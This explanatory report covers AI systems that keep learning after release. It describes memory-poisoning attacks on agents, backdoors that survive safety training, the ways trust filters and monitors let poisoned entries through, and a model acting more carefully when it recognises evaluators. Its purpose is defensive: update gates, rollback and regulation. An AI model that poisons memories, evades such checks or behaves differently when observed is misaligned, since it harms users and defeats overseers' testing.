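Some agents save every exchange, including their mistakes. The medical agent in the MINJA experiments did so because its users could not easily judge whether an answer was right. If a planted record leads to a wrong answer, the agent saves that answer too and can retrieve it as an example for a later question. Honest users can therefore unknowingly add to the bad records the attacker planted.

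An attack can also spread between agents through shared memory. One agent reads a hostile instruction and writes its own version into the common store, where other agents find it. Sunil and colleagues cite experiments in which malicious instructions spread this way. Giving each agent its own memory would contain the damage, but each would then have to learn useful lessons for itself.

### Finding and removing the poison

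An operator can delete a planted memory but first has to find it. Dong and colleagues compared numerical summaries of planted and genuine records and found that the two overlapped too much to tell apart. They then asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious questions. With instructions written for one attack on medical records, it caught 131 of 135 hostile questions, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With general instructions, it caught 123 of the medical questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones, and it caught only 53 of the 135 shopping questions.

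Checking entries one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack that uses several tasks and stored experiences that each look harmless. For example, one note might record that the finance team approves urgent payments by email, and another that a certain supplier's invoices are always urgent. A reviewer could reasonably accept each note, but an agent that retrieved both might pay a false invoice.

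When an attack changes a model's weights, the operator has no entry to read and must instead notice a change in behaviour, which the attacker may have chosen to appear only with a rare question. Sunil and colleagues point out that further training does not reliably remove such a change, citing evidence that deceptive behaviour planted in a language model can survive later safety training. The operator may have to roll back to weights saved before the attack.

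### Defences when the attacker knows them

Filtering is the most obvious defence, but a filter can reject harmless memories or accept poisoned ones. Sunil and colleagues gave each possible memory a trust score and saved only those that scored highly. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, the agent rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. When Gemini 2.0 Flash did it, the agent saved 82 of 151 entries, each with a perfect score, and 54 of those saved were poisoned. A second filter at retrieval used the same scores, so it would have let all 54 through.

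Torres and colleagues take more account of where information comes from. In the middle of their three levels of protection, a language model scores each possible memory on its type and source, and simple arithmetic turns these scores into a measure of danger:

danger = type × (1 − source)

The system rejects a memory if its danger score is 0.6 or more. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an untrusted email has a source score of 0.2, so an instruction from a stranger gets a danger score of 0.8 and the system rejects it. But contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so their danger score can never exceed 0.1, whoever sent them. The false change of address would pass this check. A separate check on usefulness and reliability might still stop it, but not if the model rated the new address as essential.

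At the strictest level, one model directly assesses whether a memory could change the assistant's behaviour, and a second model checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. Another check screens memories again when the assistant retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that their defences greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in their main tests had not designed their emails to defeat these checks, so an attacker who knew about them might succeed more often.

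Robust averages limit the influence of extreme data. A median, the middle value when all the points are in order, does not depend on how far away the most distant points are. If an attacker supplies 10% of the points and puts them all on one side, the median moves only to a value that about 56% of the honest points lie below. If honest measurements follow a bell curve and *r* is three standard deviations, the median shifts by about 0.05*r*, compared with 0.11*r* for the average in Kloft and Laskov's detector. But if honest points are spread evenly out to *r* on both sides, the median also shifts by 0.11*r*, so it gives no advantage against an attacker who stays inside the boundary.

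A median can also be slow to reflect real change. After a sudden shift, the median of the last 1,000 points stays among the old values until about 500 new points have arrived. By then, an average over the same points would have moved halfway to the new level.

Limiting how much a system learns from any one source makes attacks harder. If a developer used no more than five ratings from any account in a training round, the 100 poisoned ratings that worked in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would need 20 accounts. An attacker can still open 20 accounts or work with others, though identity checks would make this harder. A limit can also hold back honest reports, such as those from the first hospital to see a new disease.

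Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and what the system derived from it. They don't stop an attack, and an attacker who takes over a colleague's email account also gains the trust that the system gives that colleague. But once the operator discovers the takeover, they can use the records to find every memory that came from the account and every answer or training run that used those memories. Without the records, the operator could delete a false address that the attacker planted but miss a later note that repeats it.

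## Testing and limiting updates

Provenance records help an operator clean up after a bad update, but only once somebody has noticed the harm. Catching the update before release is better, whether the cause is an attacker, a badly designed reward or ordinary forgetting. A developer can test each changed version, release it gradually and limit how far it moves from a version that passed thorough tests.

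### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that test results for a learning system become less reliable over time. If an outside institute needs three weeks to test a model that changes every five hours, its report is about 100 updates out of date when it is published.

Some test findings go out of date sooner than others. A coding assistant that works with security researchers may learn enough about attacks to invalidate a report on its abilities, but still refuse the same requests. The developer could test continuously, but Chan points out that current safety evaluations cost too much for that. A system can also learn to recognise repeated tests. If it learns from every conversation, including evaluators' formal, systematic questions, it may become more careful with evaluators than with ordinary users. Evaluators can reduce this risk by switching off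 learning during tests and keeping the answers out of the training data.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants test reports to state how long their results should hold and which changes would require a new test. There is little evidence on how long this period should be. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which agents' behaviour changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats this number as a rough order of magnitude. It also warns that gradual drift may look normal at every step.

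### Testing where a system may go

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that nobody can fully test every user's version of a general-purpose system after every change. They want evaluators to study trajectories, meaning how a system's behaviour changes as it learns.

An evaluator would put many copies of the system through long simulated use in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some copies would receive inputs chosen in advance, including attacks. Others would choose their own next task or talk to simulated users who react to their answers. At regular intervals, the evaluator would pause learning, test each copy and let it continue. Tests every ten rounds would have caught the customer-service agent that became too generous with refunds.

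The evaluator could then use the results to train a monitor. Each training example would combine a system's state, the inputs it received next and the behaviour measured afterwards. If the monitor forecast, for example, an 8% chance that an assistant would become too compliant within its next 50 sessions, the operator could pause the assistant's learning. The monitor should also flag when its forecasts are becoming unreliable and when a series of inputs looks like an attack.

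Pacchiardi and colleagues report no trial of the full method in this position paper, but they cite a working forecast of how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation.

Other papers from 2026 address parts of the problem. *SafetyDrift* (2026) aims to predict when actions that look safe individually will add up to harm, such as reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email. Its tasks typically last 2 to 25 steps, so it does not forecast the effects of months of learning. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to test agents over many turns. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor that compares a system's predicted and actual behaviour and traces surprises to its data, hardware or model. They prove guarantees under stated assumptions and give an illustrative example, but do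 not report a field trial.

### Why good runs prove little

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles to their own proposal. One is that small differences between copies may grow until forecasts fail, as happens in weather forecasting. Suppose the difference doubles every ten updates. A difference of one part in a million would then reach full size after about 20 doublings, or 200 updates, which takes six weeks at one update every five hours. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three weeks.

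A system may also have several stable end states, called attractors, and its early experience may determine which one it reaches. For example, users might reward a slightly flattering assistant for flattery and so make it more flattering over time, while a slightly blunter copy might settle into giving honest advice. If every sandbox run starts from a state that leads to honest advice, the evaluator never discovers that the assistant can also become more flattering.

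One bad run is enough to prove that the system can go wrong, but good runs cannot rule it out, because they cover only the starting points and inputs that the evaluator tried. Suppose 300 runs with realistic, randomly chosen users all end well. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such runs go wrong. Among a million personal assistants, almost 10,000 could still go wrong. The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses the inputs instead of drawing them at random.

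No one knows how serious these obstacles are in real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with existing systems and designing future ones to be easier to forecast. One option is a learning rule that makes differences between copies shrink over time. Leakage works similarly in an adaptive flight controller, and both methods have the same drawback: a system that is always pulled back also loses useful things it has learned. Another option is to stop a system from accumulating more experience than a monitor can reliably forecast.

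### A release, step by step

A developer that updates shared weights can combine several safeguards in each release:

1. Save the current version, including its weights, memory, standing instructions and filter settings.
2. Train a candidate separately from the live service, on data that has passed the developer's filters.
3. Put the candidate through an update gate, a set of tests that it must pass before release.
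4. Release it to a small share of users, while everyone else keeps the old version.
5. Monitor complaints, refusals, errors and unusual changes in behaviour, and extend the release if nothing goes wrong.
6. If something does go wrong, stop learning and roll back to the saved version.

The gate should compare the candidate with a fixed, thoroughly tested version as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, losses that are each too small to fail the tests can add up. The tests also have to stay useful when correct answers change. Chan suggests checking relationships between answers. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. She notes that nobody had yet applied this method to continual learning.

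A partial release limits how many people a fault can affect, but it may be too short to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a new version gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000. With 1% of the traffic, the new version handles about 2,100 conversations in five hours, and there is an 81% chance that none of them contains a dangerous answer. After a full day, the chance is still 37%. If a dangerous answer does appear, someone also has to recognise it.

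Cursor's five-hour cycle includes a gate and monitoring, but Jackson and colleagues do not describe a rollback procedure or say whether each version goes to a small group first.

Rollback can be slow and incomplete. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, even though it knew which version it wanted. Restoring old weights does not unsend an agent's emails or delete notes that the faulty version wrote. If the restored model reads those notes, or if the developer trains on conversations with the faulty version, the fault may return. When every user has a separate memory, there is also no single earlier state to restore. A simpler fallback system can keep the service running while the operator repairs the main one.

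### How small risks add up

One update every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. Suppose that one in 200 carries a serious regression, meaning that something important gets worse, and that the gate catches 95% of these. The chance that a given update brings in a serious regression is then only 0.025%, but the chance that at least one gets through in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.05)^1,752 ≈ 35%

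These rates are assumptions, since Cursor and other developers have not published theirs. If the gate caught 99%, the chance would fall to about 8%.

Releasing updates less often helps mainly by leaving time for better tests. If the developer combined a week's changes into one release, each release would contain about 34 of the old updates and have a 15% chance of containing at least one serious regression. If the gate still caught 95% of bad releases, the chance of at least one serious regression getting through in a year would be about 33%, hardly better than before.

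A strict gate also rejects good updates. If it rejects 5% of them, it blocks about 87 good updates a year and about eight bad ones. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong with the blocked updates may start to overrule the gate.

The calculation assumes that each miss is an independent chance event, but a gate often misses a fault because it has no test for it, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. The gate then catches none of the updates with that fault, rather than 95% of them, however often the developer runs the tests.

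### Why one test set wears out

Reusing the same questions makes a gate weaker. Suppose a candidate that is no improvement has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 20 such candidates and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Pausing the model's learning during the test doesn't prevent this, because the developer still chooses versions that happen to suit those questions. Later versions then build on the chosen one.

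Checking the results too often causes a similar problem. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of the answers they were supposed to leave alone, the highest rate the test was meant to tolerate. A standard test should wrongly approve at most 5% of these updates. When they recalculated the result after every five answers and stopped as soon as the update passed, the standard test approved 33%. A test designed for continuous checking approved 3.3%.

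The safest remedy is to test every update on fresh data. If the developer reuses test data, they have to set a stricter standard each time to allow for all the earlier choices that the data influenced. Choosing among four candidates per round produces more than a million possible sequences of choices after ten rounds (4¹⁰). A developer can also keep a set of questions in reserve and use it rarely, but these questions will become outdated as the world changes.

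### Finding out where an update acted

An average score can hide how much an update has changed a model's answers. Usama and Qadir therefore ask developers to declare, before training, which kinds of question an update should affect. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can change it afterwards without being noticed. Testers then give the old and new models the same questions from outside the declared area and count how often the answers differ, which they can do without knowing the correct answers.

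In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights was trained on medical questions. The update changed 9.9% of its answers on other subjects, whereas rerunning the old model with the questions grouped differently changed 0.7%. An ordinary accuracy check would have shown a 1.1-point improvement on those subjects, even though 7.7% of the answers had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

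Another update taught the model to classify science and technology news as business. It also changed 21.8% of the model's answers on unrelated subjects. Business was always option C in the training examples, and more than 80% of those changes were switches to option C, so the model had partly learned to choose the letter C.

Usama and Qadir greatly reduced such side effects with anchoring. During training, they penalised the new model for departing from the old model's answer probabilities on ordinary questions. The table shows the share of answers that changed outside the declared areas:

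| Update | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News-filing rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |
| Four updates in a row | 19.0% | 4.3% | 41.1% | 5.8% |

Anchoring kept the large intended changes but reduced Qwen's small medical improvement. With the best settings, testers needed between 200 and 1,750 unlabelled questions to certify that an update had changed less than 5% of answers outside its area.

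However, a 5% limit is loose for safety. If one question in 1,000 concerns an emergency, an update could change every emergency answer and still be far below the limit. The method also works only where answers are easy to compare, such as multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, rerunning the unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of its replies, and the method certified no updates. It is promising for a system that sorts insurance claims, but not yet for a general chatbot that learns from conversations.

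### Limiting the distance from the tested version

A developer could also stop updates once a model's weights have moved a set distance from those of the tested version. This distance is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Changing the weights from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2 moves them about 1.4, but the network still multiplies its input by 6. Changing them from 2 and 3 to 2 and 2.5 moves them only 0.5 but shrinks every output by a sixth.

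Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same problem in a small image network. Different measures of weight change accounted for only 34–58% of the variation in how much the network forgot. A measure of change in its outputs, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, accounted for 96%. For each input it is

KL = sum over answers of (old probability × ln(old probability / new probability))

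In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Usama and Qadir found a rank correlation of 0.94 between KL divergence and changed answers outside the declared area. Part of that correlation is expected, because both quantities compare the outputs of the same two models.

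Output distance also needs careful interpretation. If an update lowers the chance that a model refuses a request from 99% to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.07. Refusal remains the most likely response, but the model now complies ten times as often. If an update lowers the chance of one answer to a two-option question from 55% to 45%, the most likely answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.02. A limit based on average distance, or on changes in the most likely answer, could miss the increase in compliance in the first example.

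Usama and Qadir also tried directly penalising changes to the model's weights, and a form of replay. With these methods, updates still changed 6.5–20.4% of the outside answers, far more than with anchoring.

A more rigorous approach is to find a range of weights within which the model provably keeps some tested property. The earlier example is a simple case, with one weight and a limit of 0.1. If training proposes a weight of 0.9, the software sets it to 0.1. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate such ranges for all the weights in a network. Their guarantee holds for any update data, including data chosen by an attacker.

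The method has given useful guarantees for fairly small classifiers of images, hate speech and reviews in several languages. The calculation becomes more conservative as networks get deeper and wider, and it can leave the early layers almost unable to change. The guarantee covers only a property that the developer can measure, on data like the test examples, so it doesn't extend to kinds of emergency missing from those examples, however many there are. With 1,000 examples, the developer has to allow about 4 percentage points for sampling error, and reducing this to 1 point takes about 15,000 examples.

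### Fixed parts, logs and internal checks

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating stable components that handle safety from those that learn, but does not describe any of its proposals as fully developed. The fixed part has to keep control over what the learning part can do, as the monitor and simple controller do in Simplex. Freezing some of a model's weights is not enough, since adapters alone removed most of the refusals in Alssum and colleagues' experiments.

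Usama and Qadir tested a version of this with language models. A fixed judge sent questions it classed as within the declared area to the updated model, and all others to the old model. This removed side effects outside the area the judge selected, but lost 10–25% of the intended change because the judge recognised only 63–77% of the relevant questions. A developer can also put a fixed filter on the system's answers. This should still catch obviously harmful text, but Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that it may miss kinds of harm that the system learned after the filter was built.

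An update log records the data, reward, test results and saved version for each update, which makes investigations much faster. Suppose a company has 1,750 saved versions and discovers a fault that persisted once it appeared. It can find the first faulty version in about 11 tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that cannot contain the start of the fault, and repeating. Storing 1,750 copies of a model with 70 billion weights takes about 245 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which a large company can afford.

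The log shows only which data came before the fault. To find the cause, the developer can retrain from the last good version without the suspect data and see whether the fault disappears. This use of logs is plausible but untested, and logs of users' conversations create privacy risks.

Checks on a model's internal mechanisms might give an earlier warning. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of trying countless harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' experiments at OpenAI offer some support, because an internal pattern linked to toxicity became more active before the model's measured behaviour got worse. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the overall change in internal activity accounted for only 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, so a useful check has to target the right features. The Oxford Martin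 AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that current methods are designed for fixed models and that researchers lack mature ways to track a mechanism as the model learns. A refusal mechanism could also remain intact but stop activating for some requests.

### The cost of waiting

When updates take a long time to test, known faults stay in place and attackers have more time to use a newly discovered weakness. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that full revalidation is often impractical, and that taking a model offline is a poor alternative when people depend on it.

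Suppose a known fault causes ten harmful answers a day, and testing its repair for 15 days instead of one would raise the share of serious regressions caught from 95% to 99%. The delay allows another 140 harmful answers. If one repair in 200 carries a serious regression, the longer tests reduce the chance of releasing one by 0.02 percentage points. If such a regression would cause 50,000 harmful answers, the longer tests prevent only ten on average, so the delay does more harm than good. Longer testing would be worthwhile only if a regression would cause more than 700,000 harmful answers, or if the repair were much riskier than an average update.

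The developer can therefore use a faster process for small, reversible repairs, such as blocking a tool, correcting a false memory or changing the standing instructions (OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o). Even these repairs need a quick test and an automatic way to undo them. New weights should still go through the full gate, because their effects are harder to predict and an attacker might create an emergency to get a poisoned update through the faster process.

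## What laws and standards require

A regulator can exclude learning after deployment, approve limits on it in advance, require developers to monitor it, or make someone pay for the harm it causes. Aviation authorities have so far excluded it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves limits in advance for medical devices. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does something similar for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and also imposes design and monitoring duties. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets rules for machines that change their own behaviour, and its Product Liability Directive determines who compensates injured people.

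Few of the European rules bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main requirements through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. In December 2026, the position is:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| FDA change plans for medical devices | In use |
| AI Act, Article 15 (feedback loops and poisoning) | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
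| AI Act, Article 72 (monitoring after sale) | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, with little to enforce yet |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws |

The high-risk rules also leave out many systems that learn from their users. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, so the rules don't apply to a bank's fraud filter. They also don't apply to coding assistants such as Cursor's Composer, or to personal assistants with memory, unless someone uses them for a listed purpose.

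### Keeping learning out of aircraft

Aviation authorities approve a design, and every aircraft built to that design must match it. An aircraft whose software rewrote itself in flight would soon stop matching. The main European guidance, a concept paper on machine learning from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), therefore covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, made the same choice for the first version of their joint AI standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

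A manufacturer could still propose its own way of showing that a learning system is safe, but it would have to persuade the agency without an accepted method to follow. That might take a lot of evidence, since X-15-3 was lost even though its adaptive controller had completed 64 earlier flights.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework for AI that assists people or works alongside them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rules are meant to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation.

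EASA has also proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. This wouldn't by itself allow learning in flight, because a model can learn by reinforcement in a simulator and then stay frozen in the aircraft.

Manufacturers can still collect flight data, retrain the model on the ground and ask for approval of the changed design. But the model cannot adapt during an emergency, as NASA's neural network on the F-15 was meant to do.

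### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its software every month might need twelve applications a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

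The agency published its first final guidance for AI in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and an updated version in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the company will handle data and retrain the model;
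- an assessment of their effects, including the risks they introduce.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application. Caption Guidance, which helps a user take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a device authorised with a plan for future changes. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law.

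A plan works only if its tests can detect a version that falls short. Suppose a program finds 92% of strokes in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners as long as the program still finds at least 90%. The company tests each new version on 200 scans that show a stroke. A version that really finds only 88% of strokes has more than a one-in-five chance of passing by finding 180 or more. A better plan would require the lower end of the margin of error to stay above 90%, which takes more scans.

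The FDA's guidance covers both automatic changes and changes made by staff, whether they apply at one hospital or to every copy of the software. Automatic local changes are by far the hardest to check. A company can test one new version thoroughly. But if 500 hospitals each had a locally adapted version, testing each one would require enough local cases with known answers, and a small hospital might take years to see 200 strokes.

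A company also can't plan for a change in circumstances that it hasn't imagined. For example, a plan that set limits only on the accuracy of sepsis alerts would not have addressed the extra alerts that hospitals received in the spring of 2020, because many of those may have been correct.

### Changes decided in advance under the AI Act

The provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, before selling it in the EU. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

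Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

This looks like the FDA's plan, but the FDA reviews each plan itself. For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment. The company that wants to update its system therefore decides whether its own limits are tight enough, and an authority may not review them until later. Medical devices that need outside certification under EU law also get an independent check of their AI.

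CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the first assessment. A vague plan, such as one that lets a hiring tool "adapt to user feedback", would cover almost any later change. The requirement for a detailed description should rule out such a plan, but the Act doesn't set a numerical limit.

CERRE gives the example of an employer that retrains a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the results may shift between groups of people. For instance, the tool might have shortlisted 30% of men and 28% of women with similar qualifications before the update, and 33% and 24% after it. If the plan allowed a gap of up to five points, the new gap of nine would exceed the limit, even if average accuracy had improved. The provider might treat the same update as routine if the plan mentioned only accuracy.

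An employer that goes further, for example by giving the tool attendance records so it can assess employees for promotion, probably makes a substantial modification and legally becomes the provider. The Omnibus strengthened the original provider's duty to help in such cases. The original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

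CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples of what counts as a substantial modification. Without them, two companies could reasonably classify the same update differently. IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange information, lists guidelines on the subject as under preparation.

General-purpose assistants fit the scheme badly because nobody has assessed them for a specific purpose. If staff in a personnel department start using a chatbot to compare applicants, there may be no earlier assessment to check its behaviour against. An agent that can choose its own steps might even start ranking applicants although nobody deployed it to do so, and CERRE thinks the current rules are poorly suited to that case.

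### Feedback loops, poisoning and monitoring

Article 15 of the AI Act contains the only design duty specifically for high-risk systems that keep learning. Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such feedback loops.

The word "biased" may be too narrow. The bank whose predictions doubled its default rate could argue that its output was unbiased because its final prediction was right on average. A court might read the word more broadly, but the text doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

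Article 15 also requires systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data. A customer who gives dishonest ratings is authorised to give ratings, but the Article probably still covers this case because it explicitly names data poisoning. The text would be clearer if it mentioned customer feedback.

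Official technical standards for these duties are late, which was one reason for the postponement. In the meantime, appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* refers developers to existing international guidance on testing and suggests anomaly detection to spot problems during use.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as set out in *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether it still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must cover the system's interaction with other AI systems. According to a recital reproduced on the same site, monitoring systems after sale is key to dealing with the risks of those that continue to learn. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

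Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when monitoring and incident reporting began to apply to AI in regulated products. This follows from the text, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and monitoring is in Chapter IX. But those three sections define which systems are high-risk and what they must comply with, so until they apply, providers must monitor compliance with requirements that aren't yet binding. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a few countries had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcement.

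Systems already on the market before the new dates are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus says that the exemption lasts as long as the design stays the same, but not whether learned changes count as design changes. For example, a hiring tool released in November 2027 that updates its weights every night might behave quite differently two years later, yet the company could argue that the tool's design, including the learning rule, had never changed. Regulators should close this gap because it favours the systems whose behaviour drifts furthest from what was tested.

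Continued learning also complicates incident reporting. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and the most widespread harm. A model that updates every five hours could change 72 times in that period. Under the Act, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause without first informing the authorities. For a learning system, the sensible way to comply is to save the weights and memory at once and stop the affected copy from learning.

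### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation deals with learning more directly, through a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An example is a system that learns to detect people near a robot arm and stops the arm. The manufacturer must have an outside body assess such a component. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", which leaves some doubt about whether the category covers models that stopped learning before sale.

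From 20 January 2027, manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

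This is close to the Simplex design, in which a fixed monitor oversees a learned controller. The design works well for a robot arm because the manufacturer can measure where the arm may go. It is harder to apply to the detector. If nightly training made the detector worse at recognising kneeling people, the arm could injure someone without leaving its permitted space.

The Omnibus did not move the January date, but it stopped the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union lists what these must reflect: the design duties, including those on feedback loops and poisoning, and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Article 43(4), which contains the AI Act's exemption for learning, is not on the list, so machine makers can't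 rely on it.

The Machinery Regulation's test for a substantial change differs from the AI Act's. An unplanned change to a machine is substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and also requires certain new protective measures, such as additional guards. Retraining that made a machine's detector slightly less accurate might not meet that test, whereas the same loss of accuracy in a hiring tool could bring the tool out of compliance with the AI Act and require a new assessment.

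### Security standards

The European standards body ETSI publishes EN 304 223, a voluntary baseline for the security of AI systems. Developers who follow it must treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. They must also record where public training data came from. The organisation running the system should examine the system's logs for drift and signs of poisoning, and must be able to restore a known good state.

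These demands are sensible and match the safeguards that an update gate and rollback provide. The weak point is the word "major", because a developer that updates its model every few hours could call each update minor unless it also had to compare each version with a fixed, tested one.

AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes threats and known defences but isn't binding. It distinguishes between poisoning that ruins a system's performance in general, poisoning aimed at particular inputs, and backdoors that respond to a hidden trigger. The emails stuffed with ordinary words that were used against SpamBayes are an example of the first kind. The distinction is useful when writing an update gate, because a test of average performance can catch general damage but will usually miss a backdoor. NIST also stresses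 the limits of existing defences, so a company can't assume that following the document makes retraining safe.

### Why compute thresholds miss later learning

For general-purpose models, the EU and some American states decide which developers face the strictest duties partly by how much computation they used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and includes computation used for later fine-tuning. Lawmakers use this measure because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate the figure before testing anything.

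A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (tokens of training text)

A model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of the EU threshold. If it then keeps learning from 10 million conversations a day, each 1,000 tokens long, this adds 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations a day. Even if all of them count towards the threshold, the model would need about 61 years to reach it.

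The Commission has a second threshold, meant as a guide, for a company that modifies someone else's model. The company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In this example, the company would reach that threshold after 500 days, by which time the model could have learned a great deal about one subject.

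In a column for Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan makes this argument with a result from the SEAL experiments. A model with a billion weights solved none of a set of puzzles at first, but solved more than 70% after learning to train on its own notes. The result shows that the total amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do in one area. It doesn't show a general rise in ability, because Zweiger and colleagues had chosen a small set of puzzles that the model could solve with the right training. The 27-billion-weight model that Fan and colleagues let edit its own weights improved without any training run.

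*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists continual learning among several ways a system can gain abilities after its developer has tested the model. Others include giving it tools, giving it secret or specialised data, and letting it compute for longer before answering. With one such method, a model with 4 billion weights matched larger reasoning models. Goemans and colleagues recommend keeping checks on the model itself and adding monitoring after release and rules for the finished system and the company behind it.

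The thresholds are still an easy way to find the few models that most need attention, and the Commission can designate a less heavily trained model if its abilities justify it. But the Commission would first have to learn about those abilities, and a company well below the threshold has no duty to report that its model has reached a dangerous level of skill while in use.

### Who pays for learned behaviour

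The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The Directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

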